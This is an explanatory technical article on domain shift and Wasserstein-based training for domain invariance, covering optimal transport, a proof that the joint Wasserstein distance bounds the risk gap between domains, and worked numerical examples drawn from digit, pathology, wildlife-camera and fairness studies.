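# Domain shift and the worst-served domain: how Wasserstein-based training tries to keep a classifier accurate on every domain

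## Domains, representations and the Wasserstein distance

In machine learning, a domain is one source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a style of drawing, and domain shift is a difference between the data from two domains. Formally, a domain is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label, the answer a classifier should give. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying such shifts, treats each of five hospitals as a domain in its tissue-slide dataset and each of 323 automatic cameras as a domain in its wildlife dataset. Within each dataset, the task is the same across domains, but the domains may differ in how the inputs look, how common each label is, or which label goes with which input.

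Two collections of digit images, MNIST and SVHN, serve as an example. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits. An older collection took its training digits from employees of the US Census Bureau and its test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators thought this domain shift made the split unsuitable for experiments, so they mixed the two groups' digits. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which has 73,257 training digits from photographs of buildings. These digits vary widely in font, colour and lighting, and some are so blurred that people misread them. Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy at about 98%.

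Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, measured how the shift between the two collections affects a small neural network. They turned the photographs grey and rescaled all images to 28 by 28 pixels, so neither colour nor image size could explain a difference. The network, trained on MNIST, correctly classified 98.79% of new MNIST digits but only 23.74% of SVHN digits. Random guessing would get about 10% right.

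### From an image to a risk

A network for this kind of task works in two stages. The feature extractor Φ computes a vector z, the representation, from the pixel values of an image (3,072 numbers for a 32 by 32 colour image). The classifier f takes z and returns a probability for each of the ten digits. Nobody decides in advance what the coordinates of z mean. Training adjusts Φ and f together, and if it goes well, images of the same digit end up with representations that are close together.

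A loss is a number for how bad a single answer is. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label: 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. The risk of a classifier on a domain P is its expected loss there:

R(P) = E[ L(f(z), y) ], where z = Φ(x) and (x, y) comes from P.

Since P is unknown, we estimate the risk by averaging the loss over a test set. The risk gap between domains P and Q is the absolute difference |R(P) − R(Q)|. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. With this loss, the MNIST-trained network of Choi and colleagues has a risk of 0.01 on MNIST and 0.76 on SVHN, so its risk gap is 0.75.

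A classifier's minimum accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any domain it was trained for. A classifier can have a small risk gap and still have a low minimum accuracy. For example, a network that guesses at random on both kinds of digit has a risk gap of zero and a minimum accuracy of 10%.

### Adaptation, generalisation, invariance

Researchers who train on several domains may have different goals. In domain adaptation, the goal is to do well on one target domain. The learner has labelled data from one or more source domains. It also has unlabelled data from the target in the setting that the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) treats as typical. Accuracy on the source domains does not count.

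Choi and colleagues tried a well-known adaptation method on the digits. It trains a new feature extractor for the target images until a second network, the discriminator, can no longer tell their representations from those of the source images. Unusually, they also tested the adapted network on the domain it had started from:

| Training | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on SVHN | Lower of the two |
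|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST only | 98.79% | 23.74% | 23.74% |
| MNIST, then adapted to SVHN | 97.84% | 32.92% | 32.92% |
| SVHN only | 57.07% | 86.86% | 57.07% |
| SVHN, then adapted to MNIST | 69.10% | 36.61% | 36.61% |

By the standard of domain adaptation, both adapted networks are improvements. But anyone who needs a single network for both kinds of digit would be worse off after adapting from SVHN to MNIST: accuracy on MNIST rose by 12 points, accuracy on SVHN fell by 50, and the lower of the two figures dropped from 57.07% to 36.61%. (If every image comes with a note of its source, one can avoid this by keeping the old feature extractor for the photographs.)

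Domain generalisation aims to make a classifier accurate on domains it has never seen. For example, a maker of diagnostic software may have slides from a few hospitals and want to sell to others. In the standard test, researchers hold out one domain, train on the rest, repeat this for every domain and report the mean accuracy over the held-out domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still follows this protocol. Some papers also report a measure of spread, such as *DGSAM* (2025), which gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the held-out domains as well as the mean. Neither figure measures accuracy on the domains used for training.

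The goal of domain invariance is to serve a fixed set of known domains equally well, using a representation in which they look alike. Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues (2021) distinguished this goal from adaptation and generalisation and proposed a way to train for it in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*. A revised version appeared under the same title in the journal *Neural Networks* (Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023). The researchers allow each domain to be only partly labelled. They also mention that such representations can help keep an image's source confidential, because if the domains look alike in z, nobody can recover from z where the image came from.

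A feature extractor can easily achieve invariance across domains by mapping every image to the same point, but the classifier then can't tell the digits apart. The representation has to remove differences between sources while preserving those between digits.

Of these aims, only domain invariance is judged by the lowest accuracy on any training domain. Adaptation uses the source domains to improve accuracy on a target domain, and generalisation is judged on domains absent from training, so in either case a poor result on one training domain is not in itself a failure. In domain invariance, the classifier will be used on the training domains themselves. Averaging accuracy across them would let a high figure on MNIST offset a low one on house numbers, which doesn't help a person whose house number is misread. Koh and colleagues also score some of their datasets by accuracy on the worst domain.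 In one of them, a classifier has to recognise land use in satellite images from regions that all appear in its training data. Its score was 32.8%, its accuracy in Africa, although it reached 55.3% in the Americas.

Koh and colleagues call that problem subpopulation shift. Andéol and colleagues treat it as related to domain invariance but distinct from it, because work on subpopulations usually deals with many small, fully labelled groups that lie close together inside one domain, whereas MNIST and SVHN differ in kind. The distinction is a matter of degree, and success is measured the same way in both cases. Learning theorists also use the name multi-distribution learning for much the same aim. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) explains that researchers in multi-distribution learning ask how many data points a learner needs to do well on the domains it has observed,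 while those in domain generalisation ask how many domains it must observe.

The intended use determines which aim applies, and the same data can serve either. If software for reading tissue slides will run only in the five hospitals that supplied the slides, the aim is domain invariance. Koh and colleagues hold out a hospital for testing, so their aim is generalisation.

### The cost of moving mass

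Training for domain invariance requires a measure of how much two domains differ in representation space. Andéol and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that compares distributions "by asking how mass should move" (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*).

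A transport plan is a table γ whose entry γ(a, b) gives the amount of mass that goes from point a to point b. Each row must add up to the mass that P has at a, and each column to the mass that Q has at b. Multiplying each entry by the distance it travels and adding up the results gives the cost of the plan. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = minimum over all plans γ of Σ γ(a, b) · ‖a − b‖.

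For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance; other Wasserstein distances raise the individual distances to a power before averaging. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) works out an example in which P has all its mass at 0 on a line and Q has all its mass at 10. There is only one transport plan, so W = 10.

When each domain has two points, there is more than one way to move the mass. Suppose the representation is a single number, with half of the MNIST images at 0 and half at 3, and half of the SVHN images at 1 and half at 5. Moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 3 to 5 gives an average distance of ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. Moving the mass at 0 to 5 and the mass at 3 to 1 gives ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5. Every other plan is a blend of these two and has an average distance in between, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.5.

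The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common way to compare distributions, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so it can be infinite when one distribution puts mass where the other has none, even if the other has mass nearby. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the example of distributions on two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite unless θ is zero, while their Wasserstein distance equals θ and shrinks steadily as training moves the segments together.

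The Wasserstein distance is useful only if distances in the underlying space are meaningful, so it is computed between representations rather than images. Goyal and Edwards (2025), in *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift*, point out that a Wasserstein distance between raw images measures how much pixel values must change, which has little to do with whether the images show the same object. For example, a white 7 on black is far from a black 7 on white in pixel space, but a good feature extractor gives them similar representations.

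### The dual form

There is a second way to compute the same distance, and it rests on the idea of a Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two inputs: the smallest K such that |g(a) − g(b)| ≤ K · ‖a − b‖ for all a and b. On a line, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 never climbs or falls more steeply than 45 degrees. The dual form of the Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in average value that such a function can show between the two distributions:

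W(P, Q) = maximum of (average of g over Q − average of g over P), over all g with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

In the example, g(z) = z has an average of 1.5 on the MNIST representations and 3 on the SVHN representations. The difference is 1.5, which equals the Wasserstein distance found from the best transport plan. Without the limit on steepness, the difference could be made as large as we like. For example, g(z) = 10z gives 15 and g(z) = 100z gives 150.

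*Approximate Uniformity in Finite Convolution Models* (2026) uses a story to make the equality plausible. A shipper offers to move the mass for you, posts a price g at every location, and charges, for each unit, the price at the destination minus the price at the origin. You accept only if no trip costs more than making it yourself, which is the limit on g's Lipschitz constant. The shipper therefore can't earn more than your cheapest plan would cost. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the theorem behind the dual form, the shipper can choose prices that earn exactly that much or arbitrarily close to it. So any plan gives an upper bound on the distance, and any permitted g gives a lower bound. In the example, the plan that costs 1.5 and the function that gives 1.5 together prove that the distance is 1.5.

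The best g need not be a straight line. If P has all its mass at 0 and Q has half at −1 and half at 1, the average of z is 0 under both. But the average of g(z) = |z| is 0 under P and 1 under Q, and this difference of 1 is again the Wasserstein distance.

The dual form is more practical for training. Finding the best plan between two samples takes time that grows with the cube of their size, according to Goyal and Edwards, and the best plan changes whenever the feature extractor does. The dual form replaces the search for a plan with a search for a function, which an auxiliary neural network, the critic, can learn to approximate.

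### Marginal and joint distributions

The Wasserstein distance between two domains depends on whether their labels are included. The marginal distribution of a domain's representations describes where its images land in the space of z and ignores their labels. The joint distribution describes both where each image lands and which digit it shows. The marginal distance is the Wasserstein distance between two marginal distributions, and the joint distance is the Wasserstein distance between two joint distributions. For the joint distance, Andéol and colleagues write each label as a vector with a 1 in the place of the right class and 0 everywhere else, append it to z and measure the straight-line distance between the longer vectors. Two images with the same z but different labels are then √2 (about 1.41) apart. The joint distance is never smaller than the marginal distance, because any plan that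 moves the representation-label pairs also moves the representations.

The joint distance can be much larger than the marginal distance. Suppose that all the images are ones or sevens, and that training has placed the MNIST ones at 0 and the sevens at 3, but the SVHN ones at 3 and the sevens at 0. If each domain has half its images at each point, the marginal distance is zero. To turn one joint distribution into the other, a plan can move each image to the other point, a distance of 3, or leave it in place and change its label, which counts as a distance of 1.41. The joint distance is therefore 1.41. A classifier that labels 0 as "one" and 3 as "seven" is right about every MNIST image and wrong about every SVHN image, and no classifier that uses only z can raise the minimum accuracy above 50%. The joint distance can bound the risk gap because it takes account of this conflict between labels,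 which the marginal distance ignores.

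## Why training on average loss can sacrifice a domain

The usual way to train one classifier on several domains is to pool their examples and minimise the average loss. If domain d supplies a share q_d of the examples, that average estimates a weighted sum of the domain risks:

R_pool = q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + … + qₙRₙ.

Many combinations of domain risks give the same pooled risk. Suppose a large hospital supplies 90% of the training slides and a small one 10%, and the pooled risk is 0.09. Both hospitals may have a risk of 0.09, but the large one could also have 0.10 and the small one 0, or the large one 0.01 and the small one 0.81. Since losses are never negative here, we can conclude only that the risk on domain d is at most R_pool / q_d. For the small hospital this upper bound is 0.9, ten times the pooled risk.

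Zhao and Gordon (2019) point out in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the total error can also stay small when a minority group of people has a large error. Andéol and colleagues start from this problem. They write that common losses give no strong guarantee that a model won't do well on one domain at the expense of another.

If one setting of the network gives every domain its lowest possible risk, that setting also minimises the weighted sum of the risks, whatever the weights. So with enough data, averaging sacrifices a domain only when no single setting is best for every domain.

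### A network with one adjustable number

Suppose the network has a single adjustable number θ. The loss at the large hospital is θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss at the small one is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The pooled loss is 0.9θ² + 0.1(θ − 1)². Its slope, 2θ − 0.2, is zero at θ = 0.1, so training settles there, with a loss of 0.01 at the large hospital and 0.81 at the small one.

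The minimax choice, which keeps the worse of the two losses as low as possible, is θ = 0.5, where both are 0.25. Moving from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the large hospital's loss by 0.24 and raises the small hospital's by 0.56. After weighting, the first change lowers the average by 0.216 and the second raises it by only 0.056, so the average improves. Ten times as many slides from each hospital would not change this, because the shares would stay the same.

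Equal shares would fix the problem in this example, but only because the two loss curves have the same shape. Suppose each hospital supplies half the slides and the losses are θ² and 4(θ − 1)², so the same distance from a hospital's best value adds four times as much loss at the second hospital. The average is now lowest at θ = 0.8, where the loss is 0.64 at the first hospital and 0.16 at the second.

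| Losses | Shares | Choice of θ | First hospital | Second hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ² and (θ − 1)² | 90% and 10% | 0.1 (lowest average) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| θ² and (θ − 1)² | 90% and 10% | 0.5 (minimax) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| θ² and 4(θ − 1)² | 50% and 50% | 0.8 (lowest average) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| θ² and 4(θ − 1)² | 50% and 50% | 2/3 (minimax) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

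In the second example, minimizing the average would lead to the minimax choice only if the first hospital had two thirds of the weight. The right weights depend on the shapes of the loss curves, which nobody knows before training. Group DRO in effect searches for such weights during training.

### Causes of unequal risk

Unequal sample sizes are the most obvious cause. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, compared fake-news detectors on posts from the Chinese network Weibo, with nine topics as domains. The largest topic, Society, has 2,615 posts and the smallest, Science, has 236. These are the results for three earlier detectors:

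| Detector | Average accuracy | Best domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMDFND | 88.65% | 97.37% (Military) | 75.00% (Science) |
| MiMOE-FND | 86.70% | 90.80% (Politics) | 83.03% (Science) |
| DAMMFND | 91.58% | 95.41% (Entertainment) | 86.96% (Military) |

MMDFND has a higher average than MiMOE-FND, but its minimum accuracy across domains is eight points lower. Science's small size may help explain its low scores, although scores measured on so few posts are also imprecise. Size can't fully explain them, because Military has only 339 posts and is MMDFND's best domain.

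Feng and colleagues then built a more balanced dataset, reducing the size ratio between the largest and smallest domains from 11.08 to 1.27. They measured disparity by adding up how far each domain's rates of false alarms and missed fakes lie from the overall rates. This score fell from 1.59 to 1.15 for MMDFND and from 0.54 to 0.34 for a detector the team had designed to narrow such gaps, but it hardly changed for DAMMFND (0.930 to 0.929). Error rates clearly still differed between domains of nearly equal size. The experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of size, because the new posts also changed the mix of labels. For example, 65% of the Military posts were fake before balancing and 24% afterwards.

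Giving every domain an equal share of the training data doesn't always improve average accuracy either. In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same satellite-image model on seven sets of 700,000 images. Six sets came from one continent each, and the seventh had equal shares from all six. The researchers then froze each model, trained a simple classifier on its representations and tested it on land-use images drawn equally from the six continents. Accuracy was 33% after pretraining on Europe alone, 23% after the equal mixture and 15% after pretraining on Africa alone. These results show that the content of the images mattered as well as their origin. Because they are averages over continents, they don't show which continent had the lowest accuracy.

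Scarce labels are a separate cause, because a domain can have a large share of the data and still have too few examples of some classes. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 546 automatic wildlife cameras. At the average camera, the two most common species account for about 4,500 images and the two rarest for about 49. A network can memorise those 49 images and still misclassify new images of the same species, so its training loss can be low while its risk is high.

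Domains may also differ in difficulty. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding ears of wheat in field photographs, which is harder where the plants grow close together. In other domains the labels may be unreliable, or the inputs may lack the information needed to determine the answer. No choice of weights can remove the risk that comes from unreliable labels or missing information.

Some features help on one domain and mislead on another. If most tumour slides at one hospital have a dark stain, darkness is a useful sign of a tumour there, but it causes false alarms at a hospital that stains everything dark. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models pretrained on tissue slides and found that the medical centre could be predicted from the models' representations more accurately than the cancer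 type. When a classifier built on these representations got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the slide resembled slides of another cancer from the same centre. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites work by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, who found that classifiers for wildlife camera images similarly rely on each camera's fixed background and so do much worse at new locations.

In the one-number example, the two hospitals' losses conflict because the network has limited capacity, with a single θ that has to serve both. Both losses could be zero if the network had a separate θ for each hospital and could identify the hospital from the slide. Real networks have millions of adjustable numbers, but they can still be too small for the variety of their domains.

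### Telling a sacrificed domain from a hard one

A high risk on one domain may mean that pooled training sacrificed it, or that the domain would be hard for any classifier. We can test this by training a model of the same kind on that domain alone. If the new model does clearly better there, pooled training sacrificed performance on that domain. If the new model is well trained and does no better, the high risk comes from the domain itself or from the limits of what the model can learn from its inputs.

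Suppose that unreadable slides add 0.5 to the small hospital's loss at every θ, so its loss is (θ − 1)² + 0.5. Pooled training still gives θ = 0.1, where the small hospital's loss is 1.31. A model trained only on that hospital's data would have θ = 1 and a loss of 0.5. Sharing a model therefore accounts for 0.81 of the 1.31, and the unreadable slides account for the other 0.5.

Koh and colleagues ran this comparison on records of New York police stops. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. They set each model's threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons, and measured precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right. For Black pedestrians, precision was 0.135 with a model trained on everyone and 0.131 with a model trained on the same number of stops of Black pedestrians only. The model trained on everyone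 had a precision of 0.362 for white pedestrians, so training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not narrow the large gap between the groups. Small samples don't explain the gap either, since more than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Precision also falls when fewer people in a group carry weapons, and Black people stopped on this suspicion were five times less likely to have one than white people.

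The same team found a different pattern when they trained networks to predict where two proteins, JUND and MAX, bind to DNA in different cell types. They scored the networks by average precision, which is high when true binding sites rank above other sites. For JUND, networks trained and tested on one cell type at a time scored 62.4, while those trained and tested on a mixture of cell types scored 54.1. For MAX, the scores were 65.4 and 64.9, so sharing a network barely lowered the score. Koh and colleagues conclude that for JUND, either the network was too small or its inputs lacked the information needed to distinguish the cell types. The size of the JUND difference is uncertain because the mixed results varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

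*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports that a breast-cancer screening model trained on one dataset, NLBSD, performed better on that dataset than models also trained on outside data, an effect known as negative transfer. Adding one outside dataset lowered performance, and adding two lowered it further. With the same decision threshold for every model, the model trained only on NLBSD caught about 66% of suspicious cases and the mixed models caught 53–55%, a difference that could affect patients. The rate of correct all-clears stayed about the same.

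Pooling can also help every domain. *Mixed Feelings* (2025) compared separate and joint training on two collections of Norwegian text, one of patient feedback and one of reviews. Joint training improved the smaller of two language models on both collections. The larger model did slightly better on each collection when trained on that collection alone. If capacity were all that mattered, joint training should have hurt the smaller model more, so perhaps the extra examples helped that model more.

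A solo model usually has less data to learn from, which weakens the comparison. If it does better despite this, that is strong evidence of a trade-off, but if it does worse, it may simply have had too few examples. Sometimes the test isn't feasible. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) trained a separate model for each domain in two tissue-slide collections, but judged the individual domains in a brain-scan and a mammography collection too small for that.

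### Gaps between domains in practice

For a benchmark published in 2021, Koh and colleagues trained a language model to recognise toxic comments on news articles. They minimised the average loss over 269,038 comments, then measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups: the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%.

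Much of that gap comes from the rarity of toxic comments. When the researchers drew toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training, accuracy on the worst group rose to 69.2% and the average fell to 89.8%. Each group contains only the toxic or only the non-toxic comments that mention an identity, so accuracy on the worst group is also lower than it would be for any identity as a whole. The groups are too small to train a separate model on each, so we don't know how much of the remaining gap arises because some groups are harder to classify.

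In the same benchmark's satellite images, more than half of the gap between accuracy in Africa and average accuracy came from change over time, which is a different problem from the averaging of regions. The classifier that did so much worse in Africa than in the Americas was trained on images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The small number of African training images is not enough to explain the gap. On new images from the training years, accuracy in Africa was 69.1%, well above the 58.4% in Europe, and Oceania, which also had few training images, did well in both periods. When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with more recent ones, accuracy in the worst region, averaged over three runs, rose from 32.3% to 48.6%.

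Pretraining on very large collections has not made newer models equally accurate across domains. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on images of living things, on images from their 546 wildlife cameras. They did not train it on any images from the camera being tested, but they gave it a list of the species to expect there. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

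The researchers trained the model further on one camera's images at a time, and the results help show whether the low-scoring cameras were simply harder. Across 20 cameras chosen to cover the full range, accuracy ran from 55.8% to 97.7% before the extra training and from 82.0% to 98.7% after it. The lowest-scoring camera rose from 55.8% to 93.4%, so its images were not especially hard. Another rose only from 77.1% to 82.0%, which suggests that difficulty or a shortage of labels limited its accuracy.

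The training method strongly affected this result. With ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, the camera's own model did better than the original at 332 of the 546 cameras and worse at the other 214. When Jeon and colleagues instead adjusted only a small set of added weights and corrected the loss for rare species, the camera's own model did better at 474. If a domain's own model fails to improve on the original, the cause may therefore be a poor training method rather than a hard domain.

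In pathology, a model's representation of an image can depend more on the hospital than on the tissue. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees a reference image and must choose which of two others is more like it. On a large cancer collection, models pretrained on tissue slides chose correctly 63–69% of the time when all three images came from the same institution, but only 18–44% of the time when the right answer came from a different one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so the models must have been matching images by hospital. The test reveals a feature that could mislead a classifier trained on all the hospitals, but it doesn't measure that classifier's risk because it only tests representations.

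More pretraining data seems to reduce the problem but not solve it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models trained on more data tended to be less sensitive to which hospital a slide came from. But correcting both the slides' colours and the models' representations did not remove the drop in performance between medical centres.

Models for chest X-rays differ widely in how well they transfer. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports that accuracy differed between a source institution and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of hospital X-rays, by 37 points for MedGemma and about 11 points for CheXagent. A difficulty common to both models could not by itself explain such different gaps.

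The world region that a model serves worst depends on the task. *GeoBiaset* (2026) reviews studies of models that predict where a photograph was taken. One study found gaps of up to 42% between the best and worst regions, and another found large drops in accuracy on African images, with predictions shifted towards richer countries. But *DisasterVQA* (2026) tested several general-purpose models on open-ended questions about disaster photographs and found that North America was the hardest region, with accuracies from 0.35 to 0.59. Several models answered every question about South or Southeast Asia correctly, which may mean that there were few questions per region. Rich countries are not usually short of training images, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the North American result.

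A higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between domains. *GeoBS* (2025) compared two pretrained satellite-image models, CROMA and SatMAE. The fine-tuned CROMA was more accurate than SatMAE on almost every dataset, but its accuracy also varied more from place to place.

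## How the joint distance bounds the difference in risk

Suppose we can pair each image in one domain with an image in the other that has nearly the same representation and the same label. If a classifier's output changes only gradually with z, its loss is nearly the same on both images of a pair, so its risks on the two domains must be close. Andéol and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this precise:

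|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ κ√(λ² + 1) · W(P, Q).

The left side is the risk gap. On the right, W(P, Q) is the joint distance, κ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and λ is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier f. The inequality holds for every f with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ, regardless of how f was trained. The published version also includes a term for the error from estimating the distance with a finite sample.

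The loss L(a, y) for a prediction a and a label y must change by at most κt when either one moves by a distance t. The absolute loss |a − y| meets this condition with κ = 1. Andéol and colleagues assume a symmetric loss, so one condition covers both arguments. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved the same inequality with a separate condition for each argument. They applied it to data that drift in small steps, such as portraits from old American school yearbooks, and added up the bounds over the steps.

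The inequality also appears in research on fairness, where the domains are groups of people. A predictor with a small λ treats similar people similarly, a property known as individual fairness. Zhao (2021) showed in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* that such a predictor must also have similar errors on two groups if the joint distance between the groups is small.

### The proof

Let γ be the cheapest plan for turning P into Q. It pairs points (z, y) of P with points (z′, y′) of Q and assigns some mass to each pair. Because the plan's rows add up to P and its columns to Q, averaging over the pairs gives both risks at once:

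R(P) − R(Q) = Σ γ · [L(f(z), y) − L(f(z′), y′)].

The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so it is enough to bound the change in loss between two paired points.

To do this, we change the features first and the label afterwards. We subtract and add L(f(z′), y), the loss for the new features with the old label:

L(f(z), y) − L(f(z′), y′) = [L(f(z), y) − L(f(z′), y)] + [L(f(z′), y) − L(f(z′), y′)].

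The left bracket is the feature part. Only the prediction changes there, so its size is at most κ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖, which is at most κλ‖z − z′‖. In the right bracket, the label part, the prediction stays the same and the label changes, so its size is at most κ‖y − y′‖. In total, the loss changes by at most

κ(λ‖z − z′‖ + ‖y − y′‖).

The joint distance, however, uses the straight-line distance between the two points, √(‖z − z′‖² + ‖y − y′‖²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two expressions. For any non-negative numbers a and b,

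λa + b ≤ √(λ² + 1) · √(a² + b²).

With a = ‖z − z′‖ and b = ‖y − y′‖, the loss changes by at most κ√(λ² + 1) times the straight-line distance. The average of that distance over the plan is W(P, Q), which completes the proof.

Only this last step needs the optimal transport plan. The proof in *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) starts from an arbitrary plan because every plan gives a valid upper bound, and the optimal plan gives the lowest. The inequality also holds for the other Wasserstein distances, but they are never smaller than the 1-Wasserstein distance, so the version given here is the strongest. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis relied on the largest distance any mass has to travel, which a few outliers can make huge even when the average distance is small.

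The dual form leads to the same result more quickly. The function that assigns to each point (z, y) its loss L(f(z), y) has a Lipschitz constant of at most κ√(λ² + 1). Dividing the function by that number gives one of the functions g over which the dual form takes its maximum. The averages of this scaled function on P and Q therefore differ by at most W(P, Q), so the risks differ by at most κ√(λ² + 1) W(P, Q). The bound can be loose because the joint distance is the maximum over all the functions g, while the difference in risk depends on only one of them.

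A large joint distance doesn't imply a large risk gap. Suppose two hospitals' domains are identical except for one coordinate of z, which is always 0 at one hospital and 10 at the other. The joint distance is 10, but a classifier that ignores this coordinate has the same risk on both.

### From the gap to the worst-served domain

With two domains, the higher risk equals the mean of the two risks plus half the gap. The theorem therefore gives

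higher risk ≤ mean risk + ½ · κ√(λ² + 1) · W(P, Q).

If one domain supplies more of the training data, we can use the pooled risk instead of the mean. In the earlier example, where the large hospital supplies 90% of the slides and the pooled risk is 0.09, the small hospital's risk could be as high as 0.9. The small hospital's risk exceeds the pooled risk by 0.9 times the difference between the two hospitals' risks. If we know that this difference is at most 0.2, the small hospital's risk is at most 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

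For k domains, let the spread be the difference between the highest and lowest risk. The highest risk exceeds the mean by at most (k − 1)/k of the spread, and it reaches this limit when all the other domains share the lowest risk. With four domains at risks 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the mean is 0.2 and the spread is 0.4, so the highest risk exceeds the mean by 0.3, three quarters of the spread. If the risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the spread is the same but the excess is only 0.1. Since the spread is a risk gap between two domains, the theorem bounds it by κ√(λ² + 1) times the largest joint distance between any pair of domains.

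A smaller gap helps the worst-served domain only if the mean risk doesn't rise too much. With two domains, cutting the gap by 0.10 lowers the higher risk only if the mean rises by less than 0.05. Andéol and colleagues expect that reducing the joint distance will make accuracy more uniform "and therefore" raise the minimum accuracy. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because the gap could also shrink if the better-served domain got worse. Their conclusion also requires the ordinary classification loss, which remains in their training objective, to keep the mean risk low.

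An experiment by Zhao shows why both quantities matter. Zhao trained a network to make numerical predictions on a dataset about law schools, with a penalty on the marginal distance between two groups of people. The paper reports the sum of the two groups' errors and the gap between them, from which we can calculate the error of the worse-served group:

| Weight of the penalty | Mean of the two errors | Gap | Error of the worse-served group |
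|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0345 | 0.011 | 0.0400 |
| 0.1 | 0.0335 | 0.011 | 0.0390 |
| 1 | 0.0295 | 0.011 | 0.0350 |
| 5 | 0.0335 | 0.008 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | 0.0345 | 0.006 | 0.0375 |

The heaviest penalty nearly halved the gap. But the worse-served group had its lowest error at a penalty weight of 1, where the gap was as large as without a penalty and the mean of the two errors was lower. These differences are small, and over five runs without the penalty, the mean had a standard deviation of about 0.005. The penalised networks, unlike the original, had a cap on the size of the predictor's weights, and this cap also limits λ. Zhao suspects that the cap caused the improvement at a penalty weight of 1.

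### An example with two points per domain

Let the representation be a single number z and the label y be 0 or 1. Because the label is a single number, two different labels are 1 apart rather than 1.41. Half of domain P is at (z, y) = (0, 0) and half at (4, 1). Half of domain Q is at (1, 0) and half at (3, 1). The classifier is f(z) = z/4, which we can read as the probability of label 1, and the loss is the absolute loss. So κ = 1, λ = 1/4 and κ√(λ² + 1) ≈ 1.03.

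On P, the classifier outputs 0 and 1, which match the labels, so its risk is 0. On Q, it outputs 0.25 for a label of 0 and 0.75 for a label of 1, so its risk is 0.25. The optimal transport plan moves each point of P to the point of Q with the same label, a distance of 1. The joint distance is therefore 1, and the theorem bounds the difference in risk, 0.25, by 1.03.

If we swap the labels in Q, its points become (1, 1) and (3, 0). The marginal distance is still 1, because the representations have not changed. Moving each point to its neighbour in z and changing its label covers a distance of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, while keeping the labels would mean moving each point by 3. The joint distance takes the shorter option, so it rises to 1.41. The bound rises to 1.46, and the risk on Q rises to 0.75.

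Next, suppose that training moves Q's representations from 1 and 3 to 0.1 and 3.9, much closer to those of P. The effect depends on the labels:

| Points of Q | Marginal distance | Joint distance | Risk gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.031 |
| (1, 1) and (3, 0) | 1 | 1.414 | 0.75 | 1.458 |
| (0.1, 0) and (3.9, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.103 |
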